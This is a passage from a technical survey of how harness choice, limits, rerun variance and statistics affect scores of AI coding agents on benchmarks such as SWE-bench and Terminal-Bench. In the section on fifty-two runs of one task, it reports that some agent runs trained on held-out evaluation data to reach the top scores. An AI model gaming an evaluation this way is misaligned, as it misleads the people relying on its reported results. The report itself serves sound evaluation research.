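| Williams and colleagues | 120 seconds | 350 | 3.5 hours |
| Hu and colleagues | 180 seconds | 250 or 300 | 6 hours |

The 30 seconds in the first row are the harness's default, and a large project's tests can take longer than that. In the code that SWE-bench (2025) published in a post about GPT-5, the harness stops a command that runs too long and sends the model a message saying so, with any output so far. An agent can avoid the limit by running the tests in the background and checking on them later, and some of the agents that Dan and colleagues studied spent time waiting for such jobs. A model that doesn't do this may submit an untested patch. That probably matters, because runs in which the agent tested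 its code after the last edit had about twice the odds of success, with harness, programming language and length of run held constant. Agents that test their work may also be better in other ways, so testing may not explain the whole difference.

A step limit affects some models much more than others. In *CrossSWE*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested five models in mini-SWE-agent on tasks that require changes to several projects at once. GPT-6.1 Sol took 33 steps on average and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next took 182, both well under the limit of 300. With a limit of 120, three of the five models would have exceeded it on an average run, and the ranking would have depended partly on how much each model does in a step.

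Generous limits mostly solve this problem. In the *SWE-Serve* tests, only 2.4% of attempts by the models' best configurations failed because they reached the step or time limit. Generous limits are fairer but more expensive, since failing agents often keep working until something stops them.

It also matters whether the model is told about the limit. Ma and colleagues found that agents tended to use all their commands exploring the project and then submit nothing. They changed the harness to include the number of commands used so far in every report. This is a small change to the agent-computer interface, like those SWE-agent's designers made in 2024. It would help a model that plans badly more than one that submits early anyway.

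Developers may also have trained a model with other tools, such as those in Claude Code or Codex. A model that learned to edit files with one of those tools might do worse with only a shell. Epoch AI uses more than one set-up in its own SWE-bench tests. It treats tools for OpenAI models newer than GPT-5.1 separately, and in February 2026 it added Claude Code and Codex as harnesses.

The best models can do well without their developers' own tools. Among the 11 models that Williams and colleagues ran in mini-SWE-agent, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol shared the top score, 75%. But both might have scored higher in Claude Code and Codex, and weaker models may depend more on the tools they trained with.

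A model trained in mini-SWE-agent may also have an advantage on the leaderboards that use it. SWE-agent's developers recommend mini-SWE-agent for training, on the grounds that a model is then less likely to become dependent on one harness's special features. Readers can't correct for the advantage unless model developers say which harnesses they used in training.

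## How much identical runs differ

A model's score can change from run to run even when the harness stays the same. An agent run twice on the same 500 tasks will fail some tasks it passed the first time and pass some it failed. The two totals are usually within a few points of each other, but the top agents on a leaderboard are often that close too.

### Why a second run differs

A language model writes in *tokens*, pieces of text about as long as a short word. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the software that runs it normally uses those probabilities to draw one at random. Even at temperature zero, where there is no random draw, rounding can change which token is chosen.

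In one example from Bjarnason and colleagues, the model Qwen3-32B had to add a feature to Django's Paginator, which splits long lists into pages. Two runs at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax. The second searched a whole folder, read more of the code and solved the task. One pair of runs can't prove that the wording caused the failure, since the runs could have diverged later anyway. But small differences have many chances to grow during a long run.

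A hosted model can also change while its name stays the same, because the company running it can alter the software, server load or request routing. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) fixed the versions of their harnesses but point out that no team using a hosted model can hold these other factors constant.

Runs can also differ because a slow reply or a busy machine pushes a command past its time limit. Using a language model as the grader adds further variation. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images and tools, reran two agents three times each and found standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 points. Grading fixed trajectories three times gave standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 points. Three repeats give only a rough estimate, but the grader clearly added a meaningful amount of noise.

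### Ten runs of each agent

Bjarnason and colleagues have the largest study of this kind on SWE-bench Verified. They ran three models in two harnesses at two temperatures, ten times each, which makes 60,000 trajectories. DeepSWE-preview is a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding, Devstral-2 is a larger coding model from the company Mistral, and nano-agent is the researchers' own minimal harness. The table gives the average success rate and the standard deviation across the ten runs:

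| Model | Harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

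An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero didn't reduce the spread in any row, but it did delay the first difference between runs. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position of that difference moved from token 5 to token 56. DeepSWE-preview also scored 11 points lower at temperature zero in one harness and 15 points lower in the other, so a tester who uses temperature zero for reproducibility may get a much lower score without more stable results.

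How many runs does a comparison need? Suppose the true difference between two agents is Δ and each agent's score has a standard deviation of σ from run to run. The number of runs per agent is then

n ≥ 2 × ((z₁ + z₂) × σ / Δ)²

Here z₁ = 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and z₂ = 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With these values, n is about 15.7 × σ²/Δ². At the median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. On 500 tasks, detecting the 1-point difference would take 36,000 attempts across the two agents.

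### Tasks that flip while the average holds

Yang and colleagues ran SWE-agent six times in 2024. The average score hardly changed between runs, even though individual tasks kept switching between solved and unsolved, because most of the switches cancelled out. If 20 tasks switch and each is equally likely to go either way, the total number solved typically changes by only four or five.

This gives a cheap way to estimate the noise in a score. If two runs of one agent disagree on a share f of N tasks, and the tasks vary independently, the standard deviation of the score from run to run is

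σ = √(f / 2N)

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) reran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 SWE-bench Verified tasks, of which it solves 81% to 84%. They found that f, the share of tasks that flipped between identical runs, was 6% to 8%. At 7%, a score on 500 tasks would have a σ of 0.84 points. The older study's typical σ of 1.5 points implies that about 22% of tasks flipped.

With the smaller σ, detecting a 2-point difference takes 3 runs per agent instead of 9, and a 1-point difference takes 11 instead of 36. The older numbers are therefore probably too high for a strong model on this benchmark, but they may be too low for small sets of difficult tasks. Liu and Han found that a rerun typically flipped 13% of results on the 45 hardest tasks, which makes σ about 3.8 points.

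### Error bars for 500 tasks at 80%

The usual formula for the standard error of a success rate p on N tasks is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / N)

For a score of 80% on 500 tasks, the standard error is 1.8 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 76.5% to 83.5%. This standard error is about twice the 0.84 points from rerunning because it treats the 500 tasks as a sample from a larger supply of similar ones, and another sample might have been easier or harder. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates these sources of uncertainty for the same reason.

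More runs help with one question much more than with the other. Assuming that 7% of tasks flip between runs:

| Runs of the whole benchmark | Standard error for these 500 tasks | Standard error for tasks like these |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 points | 1.79 points |
| 3 | 0.48 points | 1.65 points |
| 10 | 0.26 points | 1.60 points |

To test whether a change to an agent raised its score on SWE-bench Verified, researchers should run the agent several times and can use the first column of errors. The other column gives the error in estimating how often the agent will fix bugs in general. Ten runs barely reduce that error, and reducing it substantially would require more tasks.

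Comparing two agents is easier than these numbers suggest if both attempted the same tasks. A hard task tends to be hard for both, so its difficulty mostly drops out when the comparison goes task by task. Let b be the number of tasks that only agent A solves and c the number that only agent B solves. The difference in success rate and its standard error are

d = (b − c) / N and SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N

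Suppose agent A solves 400 of the 500 tasks and agent B solves 390. If A alone solves 30 and B alone solves 20, the difference d is 2 points with a standard error of 1.4. Treating the two scores as independent would give a standard error of 2.6. Even with the smaller standard error, the 95% interval runs from about −0.8 to 4.8 points, so one run of each agent can't establish that A is better. A real lead would have to be about 4 points to be detected four times in five, and larger if the agents disagreed on more tasks. Liu and Han put the required lead at about 5 points for their 445 tasks.

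A reader can make this calculation only if both developers publish their results for each task. With only the two overall percentages, the reader has to use the wider error.

### Why 812 tasks can count as fewer

The standard error formula assumes that tasks are independent, but WebArena's 812 tasks come from 241 templates. If tasks from the same template always passed or failed together, WebArena would provide only as much information as 241 independent tasks.

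The truth lies somewhere between. Let n̄ be the average number of tasks per template, here 3.37, and let ρ be the correlation between the results of two tasks from the same template. For templates of roughly equal size, the number of independent tasks that would be equally informative is N / (1 + (n̄ − 1)ρ). At the 75.7% of the best published WebArena agent:

| Correlation within a template | Equivalent independent tasks | Standard error |
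|---|---|---|
| 0 | 812 | 1.5 points |
| 0.5 | 372 | 2.2 points |
| 1 | 241 | 2.8 points |

The correlation is certainly below 1, since GPT-4 rarely solved every version of a template, though stronger agents may be more consistent.

If the individual results are available, a *clustered* standard error can be calculated without guessing ρ. The calculation subtracts the average from each task's result (1 or 0), adds up these differences within each template, squares the sums, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by N. Failures shared within a template therefore add up instead of being treated as independent. *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, follows Miller's 2024 advice to use clustered errors together with question-by-question differences.

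The same concern applies to SWE-bench Verified, since nearly half of its tasks come from Django. The 1.8-point figure above is therefore probably a little too small.

### At least once, or every time

An average of 80% could describe an agent that reliably solves four-fifths of the tasks, or one that has an 80% chance on every task. Two measures distinguish them. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. If a tester runs each task m times and the agent solves task i in cᵢ of them,

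pass@k = (1/N) Σᵢ [1 − C(m − cᵢ, k) / C(m, k)]

pass^k = (1/N) Σᵢ C(cᵢ, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. For a task solved in 8 of 10 runs, any five runs include at least three successes, so the task adds a full 1 to the sum for pass@5. It adds only 56/252, or 0.22, to the sum for pass^5, because few choices of five runs avoid both failures.

For 500 tasks at 80%, the results depend on how the failures are spread:

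| Chance of solving each task | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% on every task | 99.97% | 32.8% |
| Certain on 365, even odds on 70, none on 65 | 86.6% | 73.4% |
| Certain on 400, none on 100 | 80.0% | 80.0% |

The middle row is one pattern that would make 7% of tasks flip between runs, so it is probably the most realistic for a strong model on SWE-bench Verified. For the weaker models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the gap was wider. Devstral-2 in nano-agent had a single-attempt rate of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had 34.4%, 52.9% and 15.5%, so it solved fewer than half as many tasks reliably as its ordinary score suggests. (Their introduction gives 24.9 points as the largest gap between the two measures, but that number is the largest rise from one attempt to pass@5. DeepSWE-preview's full gap is 37.4 points.)

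The right measure depends on the use. A company that lets an agent handle customers' refunds cares about pass^k. The pass@k measure is relevant when someone can tell which attempt worked, but users don't have the benchmark's hidden tests to check with.

### Fifty-two runs on one task

Many teams choose an agent by trying a few candidates on one of their own tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested how well this works. Each agent had to improve a program that predicts whether a flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. The score was the program's AUC, the chance that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one, on a million flights that the agents never saw. The starting program scored 0.7148.

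Three harnesses were each run with two models, 52 times per pairing. With runs that broke the task's data rules excluded, the averages of the six pairings differed by at most 0.0095, while repeated runs of a typical pairing had a standard deviation of 0.0107. When two pairings with the same model were compared on the average of three runs each, the weaker pairing came out ahead in 28% to 44% of all possible draws, where random guessing would pick the weaker one 50% of the time.

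In a further comparison with a larger model, they estimated that separating the best and worst harness would take 39 runs of each on that model and 113 on the smaller one. These estimates depend on the observed gaps, so they are illustrations rather than a general rule. The larger model raised the average by 0.0091, a difference of 7.1 standard errors over about 150 runs per model, but a single run of each model would still have favored the smaller one 28% of the time.

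The study's results are much noisier than a benchmark score because they come from only one task. Averaging over 500 independent, equally variable tasks would divide the noise by about 22. The study also covers just one kind of work and uses a continuous score, so its percentages don't apply to SWE-bench.

Running an agent a few times is more useful for getting a good result than for ranking agents. Choosing the best rule-abiding program out of three, by its score on data the agents were allowed to use, raised the median AUC by 0.0081, nearly as much as switching to the larger model. This required first excluding programs that broke the rules. Ten of the 312 runs had trained on data reserved for evaluation or computed features from the batch they were scoring, and they included the seven highest scores.

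### Machine and time limits

Repeated runs on one computer don't show how that computer affects the scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) began when the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, didn't match those on the official leaderboard. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processor time for each task. Anthropic's system stopped any container that exceeded this amount, even for a moment, while the leaderboard's system allowed short peaks above it.

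Anthropic then ran the same Claude model in the same harness under six resource limits, from strict to none. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the success rate rose by 6 points. Raising the limit to three times the recommendation removed most of the errors but changed the success rate by no more than chance would, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Most of the gain came beyond that point, where success rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6 points, because agents could now use methods that need a lot of memory.

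In one task that requires fitting a statistical model, some models start by installing a large set of data-science packages. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory before they have written any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library and stay under the limit. The choice of machine can therefore favor one model over another, and repeating the runs doesn't correct for this.

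SWE-bench is less sensitive to memory. Anthropic's average score over ten attempts at each of 227 tasks rose by 1.54 points with five times the memory. If two runs disagree on a tenth of those tasks, chance would give such a difference a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so the effect is probably real but small. Anthropic's staff also noticed that success rates changed with the time of day, perhaps because the model's servers respond more slowly when busy, but they haven't measured this. They advise skepticism about leads under 3 points unless both agents ran on documented, matching set-ups.

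A run that hits the time limit can be recorded as a failure even if it has already solved the task. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) found that 22 of 81 coding runs cancelled at the time limit had already produced a patch that passed the tests. If the 792 runs Arjmandi graded include all 81, counting every cancelled run as a failure would lower the overall success rate by 2.8 points.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 has adopted Anthropic's method of giving tasks ample resources and then choosing limits that don't affect the scores. Every task now allows eight hours, which the strongest models rarely or never reach. Testers must run every agent again when the first digit of the benchmark's version number changes, as it does for a change in memory or time, but they only need to regrade the stored runs when the second digit changes.

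Even without a time limit, models can use very different numbers of tokens. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion on its leaderboard run, while Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) finds that newer models gain more than older ones from extra computing, so a low fixed budget can hide part of their lead. A tester who reports scores at several budgets doesn't have to pick one that suits every model, but each budget needs its own repeated runs.

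## Comparing agents that run in different harnesses

When two agents on a leaderboard differ in both model and harness, either could explain the gap between their scores, and published results rarely show which. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, looked for earlier results on nine agent benchmarks. They found only two where anyone had run at least four of the models they were studying in the same harness.

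Several studies have since kept the model fixed and swapped the harness. Some found that the harness mattered more than the model, while others found that the harness hardly changed the success rate but could multiply the cost. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in which models and harnesses were compared.

### What goes into a score

Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026), in *ShellBench*, ran 19 models in five harnesses on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from a folder of emails and saved web pages. These are the success rates of two of the models in two of the harnesses, in percent:

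| | Codex | Claude Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.7 | 55.4 | 60.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 60.0 | 63.0 | 61.5 |
| Average | 62.4 | 59.2 | 60.8 |

OpenAI makes the model GPT-6 Astra and the harness Codex, and Anthropic makes the model Claude Fable 5.2 and the harness Claude Code. Each model beats the other when both run in its maker's harness.

To separate the causes, write the result of one attempt (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure) as a sum:

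r = μ + Tᵢ + Mₘ + Hₕ + Iₘₕ + ε

Here μ is the overall average, Tᵢ is how much easier task i is than the average task, and Mₘ and Hₕ are how much better model m and harness h do than average. Iₘₕ is the *interaction*, the extra amount model m gains or loses in harness h. ε covers everything else, including chance and any tasks that suit one agent.

If all agents attempt the same tasks, T averages out. In the table, μ is 60.8. M is +0.7 for Fable and −0.7 for Astra, and H is +1.6 for Codex and −1.6 for Claude Code. The interaction is +3.1 when the model and harness come from the same company and −3.1 when they don't. In a two-by-two table, the models' ranking reverses between harnesses whenever the interaction is larger than the model effect, as it is here.

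Koc and colleagues give no error bars, but their other figures can be used to estimate how much scores vary between runs. They ran each agent three times on each of 100 tasks at each of three effort settings, so each score in the table comes from 900 attempts. Across harnesses, Astra passed all three attempts in 48.8% of cases and at least one in 75.1%, so its results were mixed in 26.3%. If the attempts are independent, the standard error from run-to-run variation is about 1 point for each score and about 1.4 points for the difference between two scores. The gaps of 4.7 and 7.6 points are too large to be run-to-run noise, although a different set of 100 tasks could produce different gaps.

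### Three designs for a comparison

| Design | Question it answers | Result for Astra and Fable |
|---|---|---|
| Every model in one harness | Which model does best in that harness? | Astra leads by 4.7 points in Codex, Fable by 7.6 in Claude Code |
| Each model in its maker's harness | Which finished product does best? | Astra leads by 1.7 |
| Every model in every harness | How much do the model, the harness and the pairing each contribute? | Astra leads by 0.6 on average over five harnesses |

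The cheapest design is to run every model in the same harness, as some leaderboards do with mini-SWE-agent. This ranks the models fairly in that harness, but the ranking may not hold in another.

The second design suits someone choosing a product. It can't show whether a good result comes from the model or the harness, and it doesn't necessarily show each model at its best. Of the eight OpenAI and Anthropic models in ShellBench, only Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna did best in their maker's harness. Liu and Han also ran DeepSeek's V4-Flash model in DeepSeek's own harness, where it solved 21 of 45 difficult tasks, compared with 19 to 23 in the three other harnesses.

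Only the third design can measure the interaction. It requires many attempts (84,600 for ShellBench), and its averages still depend on which harnesses are included. Fable leads by 1.5 points on average over the two harnesses in the first table but trails slightly over all five.

Zhang and colleagues accept the first and third designs for comparing models, as long as the developers disclose the harness. For the third, they suggest testing at least two models in two harnesses that differ in a way likely to matter.

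### Studies that found large effects

Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 attempts, at a cost of about $40,000. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a 50-task subset, they compared SWE-agent with a general-purpose harness that they also used for science and customer-service tasks. SWE-agent did better in 11 of 12 comparisons.

Zhang and colleagues quote some of the gaps from the leaderboard. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of these tasks in SWE-agent and 34% in the general-purpose harness, while GPT-5 solved 46% and 12%. Even with only 50 tasks, the 95% interval for Claude's 34-point difference runs from about 16 to 52 points, so the effect is real. But it comes from comparing a harness built for repairing code with a general-purpose one.

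Kapoor and colleagues ran Online-Mind2Web in two harnesses built for the web, Browser Use and SeeAct. Claude models did better in Browser Use and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct, so testing in only one harness would have favored one company's models. On WebArena, removing one sentence from the prompt nearly tripled GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment with three models, three harnesses and 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks. They built the harnesses themselves. The minimal one keeps the whole history and never retries a failed tool. The improved one shortens the history, offers fewer tools and retries after some failures. The full one also checks the agent's work at each step and can return to an earlier state. These are average success rates over two runs, in percent:

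| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Switching harnesses changed a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while different models' scores within the same harness differed by at most 5 points. A different model scores highest in each column. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models.

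That ratio depends heavily on the design, and they don't present it as universal. They picked three models that were almost tied on a coding leaderboard, with scores from 44.6 to 45.4, and then built harnesses that ranged from bare to elaborate. The changes in ranking also depend on small gaps, such as half a point between GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 in the improved harness, and averaging two runs doesn't help much with only 100 tasks. The totals from the two runs are surprisingly close, never differing by more than one task. If 7% of the tasks had flipped between runs, the totals would typically have differed by two or three.

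Their survey of published results also shows the same model scoring differently in different harnesses. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in the benchmark's standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. For SWE-bench Verified, they cite Epoch AI, which reported differences between harnesses of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Different teams built these harnesses and put different amounts of work into them, so the gaps don't show which features helped.

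*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared seven finished harnesses with ten models on 274 office, business and software tasks, with one attempt each. A program gives partial credit for each completed part of a task. For nine of the models, the average score differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points between the best and worst harness. For Qwen3.8-27B, it differed by 39.2 points, from 25.9 in Goose to 65.1 in OpenCode. No harness was best for every model.

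With many harnesses, the gap between the best and worst scores exaggerates the harness's effect. If seven identical harnesses had scores with a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best and worst would still differ by about 4 points on average. The 5-point gaps could therefore be mostly due to chance, though Qwen's gap clearly isn't.

Yao and colleagues have a better test of the benefit of matching models to harnesses. They used some of the tasks to pick the best harness for each model, then tested those choices on the remaining tasks. Compared with using one shared harness, this raised the share of fully completed tasks by about 2.6 points and changed the average score by less than 0.2. An earlier version of the study reported a spread of 23.8 points across six harnesses, a figure other papers still quote. In the revised version, the seven harnesses average between 59.7 and 66.3.

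### Studies that found small effects on success

Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, with internet access blocked. All seven attempted the 45 hardest usable tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and four also attempted the other 447. On the larger set, the differences in success rate were as follows, in percentage points with 90% intervals:

| Model | Claude Code minus mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code minus OpenCode |
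|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −1.8 (−4.7 to 1.1) | 2.9 (−0.3 to 6.1) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1.4 (−3.7 to 1.0) | 7.9 (4.8 to 10.9) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.6 (0.0 to 3.2) | −0.2 (−1.8 to 1.4) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.0 (0.4 to 3.9) | 1.8 (0.2 to 3.5) |

Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with an interval of −0.9 to 1.2. Claude Code is a large commercial product and mini-SWE-agent is deliberately minimal, so this is strong evidence that an elaborate harness isn't generally better at fixing bugs.

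Some pairings of model and harness still mattered. Qwen3.8-27B did badly in OpenCode, apparently because some of its replies reached the limit on output length. Claude Code prompts the model to continue when that happens, but OpenCode doesn't, and 34 of its attempts ended that way, of which 33 failed. Raising the limit on the affected tasks increased the passes from 86 to 99 out of 146, which supports this explanation but could still be chance (p = 0.076). But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hardest tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent (90% interval 7 to 23).

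Their reruns also show how easily a harness effect can appear by chance. In the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant gap in that run alone. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

In the three-harness test that Dan and colleagues ran on SWE-Bench Pro V2, with one counted attempt at each of the 642 tasks, the success rates in percent were:

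| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

The harness accounts for only 0.3% of the variance in whether an attempt passed, but Inkling scored 7.5 points lower in Pi than in OpenCode (95% interval 4.7 to 10.2). These results are compatible because most of the variance in single attempts comes from the tasks (32%) and unexplained variation (65%). Even the choice of model accounts for less than 3%.

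Smaller studies also found modest effects. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. With the model fixed, success rates differed by 0 to 8 points. The 95% interval for the largest gap runs from 0 to 18 points, which is consistent with either no effect or a large one. Dickson (2026), in *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost*, describes HarnessTax, a Berkeley study that ran seven models in Claude Code, Codex and Pi on 60 tasks, with three attempts at each. The harness changed success rates by only a few points.

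### The cost of the same result

Liu and Han found that, with the same model and tasks, the most expensive harness cost 3% more than the cheapest in one case and about four times as much in another. The largest gap was for GLM-5.3-Flash on the 45 hardest tasks. In the first run, an attempt cost 1.81 yuan in Claude Code, 0.97 in mini-SWE-agent and 0.56 in OpenCode.

A harness sends its instructions and tool descriptions to the model at every step. These take up about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. The harness also resends the history, which grows with each step, so total token use also depends on the number of steps. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens of the three despite having the shortest instructions. It took 141 steps, compared with 104 for Claude Code.

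Other studies also show that cost depends on the pairing of model and harness. Dan and colleagues found that Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, while GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in every harness. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol cost nearly three times as much to run in Nanobot as in OpenClaw, and that it completed fewer tasks in full in Nanobot.

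Vats and Golev report a much larger gap, with OpenCode using about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. That figure is doubtful because the two harnesses count tokens differently. With the model Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose reported about 28,000 tokens per solved task and solved 48% of the tasks, or about 13,500 tokens per attempt. Over an average of 18 turns, that is 750 tokens a turn, less than even mini-SWE-agent's short opening prompt. Goose's total probably leaves out most of the text it sends repeatedly. In Harness-Bench, which counts all the tokens sent to and from the model, Goose averaged 249,000 per task and OpenCode 331,000.

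### Why the studies disagree

The sum from the start of this section makes the studies easier to compare. Leaving out the task and unexplained terms, these are the shares of the variance between agents' scores that come from each source, calculated from the published scores:

| Study | Model | Harness | Pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: three nearly tied models | 3% | 88% | 9% |
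| Dan and colleagues: three open-weight models | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| Koc and colleagues: all 18 models tested in every harness | 94% | under 1% | 5% |
| Koc and colleagues: the five best of those models | 19% | 40% | 41% |

(The pairing column includes some chance variation.)

The last two rows come from the same experiment. Koc and colleagues tested models whose average scores ranged from 19% to 62.5%, so the choice of model matters most. The harness and the pairing of model and harness matter much more among the top five models, which score within four points of each other. The last row is the relevant one for someone choosing between leading models, though selecting models by their scores makes them look a little more alike than they are.

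The measured difference also depends on which harnesses are compared. Zhang and colleagues compared a deliberately bare harness with improved versions of it, whereas Liu and Han compared three products whose developers had already fixed the obvious problems. Poor installation can produce an even larger difference. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one.

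Stronger models might also depend less on their harness. In Harness-Bench, models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses, with a rank correlation of −0.76. In *ANCHOR* (2026), a test of whether coding agents respect constraints, GPT-5.4-Mini scored 58.5% in the OpenCode harness and 30.8% in Cline, while the full GPT-5.4 differed by only 2.9 points. Hu and colleagues found that the benefit of a complex harness shrank steadily as Qwen models got stronger, but rose and fell for DeepSeek models. They suggest that a very weak model can't make use of a complex harness and a very strong one doesn't need it.

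ShellBench doesn't fit this explanation. The median gap between a model's best and worst harness was 9.6 points for its five strongest models and 6.2 for its five weakest. Model strength may matter more for coding, where developers have trained models heavily, than for sorting through someone's emails and receipts.

The harness can matter a lot when context is limited. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) gave a model a context of 20,480 tokens and changed one harness so that it shortened old results and intervened when the agent got stuck. The number of solved tasks rose from 43 to 72 out of 169, and three other models improved too. Dan and colleagues' models had room for a million tokens, so they needed such help much less. In Liu and Han's tests, Qwen3.8-27B ran out of context on 11 of the 45 hard tasks when it ran in mini-SWE-agent, which never shortens the history. But the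 other two harnesses also failed most of those 11 tasks, so running out of context probably prevented few successes.

Scores near the top of the scale have little room to differ. Kimi K3's rates of 96.0% in Pi and 97.7% in OpenCode are only 1.7 points apart, but it failed about 26 times in Pi and 15 times in OpenCode. On the 51 Hard tasks, its gap between harnesses grew to four tasks, or 8 points, and Inkling's grew to 22 points. However, GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 Hard tasks in all three harnesses. Liu and Han's hardest tasks also left plenty of room for scores to differ, yet the average differences between harnesses were at most 1.5 points. A ceiling effect can therefore explain only some of the small differences.

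The type of interface seems to matter less for current coding models than it did for GPT-4 Turbo in SWE-agent. Liu and Han took away Claude Code's file-editing tools, then its shell, and each time Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual result on the 45 hard tasks. They also cite *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) for the finding that capable models do as well with only a shell, at lower cost. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compared ordinary commands with MCP, a standard for connecting tools to models, in seven harnesses. The harness affected cost more than the type of interface did, but the study used only one software task. The interface could matter more on the web, where it determines whether the model sees a screenshot or an outline of the page.

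A model may also do better with tools it used in training. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) describes a training method that improved one model by 0.6 points in its own developer's harness and by 22.6 points in Codex. The gain may have been smaller in the developer's harness because the model was already familiar with it. Familiarity could also explain why Astra and Fable each did better than expected with their own developer's tools, although most other models in ShellBench show no clear advantage of this kind.

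Small samples make all of these explanations harder to test. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison using 45 tasks and one run per harness would detect even the largest possible difference less than 80% of the time. Finding no significant difference on so few tasks is therefore weak evidence that the harnesses perform equally well. Liu and Han's results on the larger set are more informative because the intervals exclude large effects for most pairings.

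### Shared interfaces

Benchmarks and harnesses often come with incompatible software, so someone has to write code to connect them, and errors in that code can make an agent look worse than it is. Kapoor and colleagues reduced this work by requiring each harness to provide a single Python function that takes a task and returns a result. Their system then runs the attempts on hundreds of machines and records the tokens used and the cost.

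BrowserGym, an open-source library from ServiceNow, provides a common interface for web benchmarks such as WebArena and WorkArena. An agent can receive pages in the same formats and use the same actions on each, so its developer doesn't need to connect it to each benchmark separately. This makes it easier to change only the model or only the prompt. But the page formats and actions are part of the harness, and using the same ones for every model can favor some models. An agent that needs its own browser tools may have to run without them.

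Harbor does a similar job for tasks in containers. It starts a container for each attempt, runs the chosen harness inside and grades the result with the benchmark's tests. Liu and Han, Dan and colleagues, and Vats and Golev all used it, and the ShellBench tasks use its format.

Harbor can give every harness the same tasks and tests, but it can't make their controls match. Vats and Golev limited Goose and OpenHands to 40 turns but couldn't set a limit for OpenCode through Harbor, and between 12% and 29% of OpenCode's recorded runs reached or exceeded 40 turns. In Liu and Han's study, Claude Code needed a compatibility layer to use other companies' models. They checked the layer's effect with Claude Opus 5.5, which doesn't need it. On the 45 hard tasks, Opus passed 36 or 37 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

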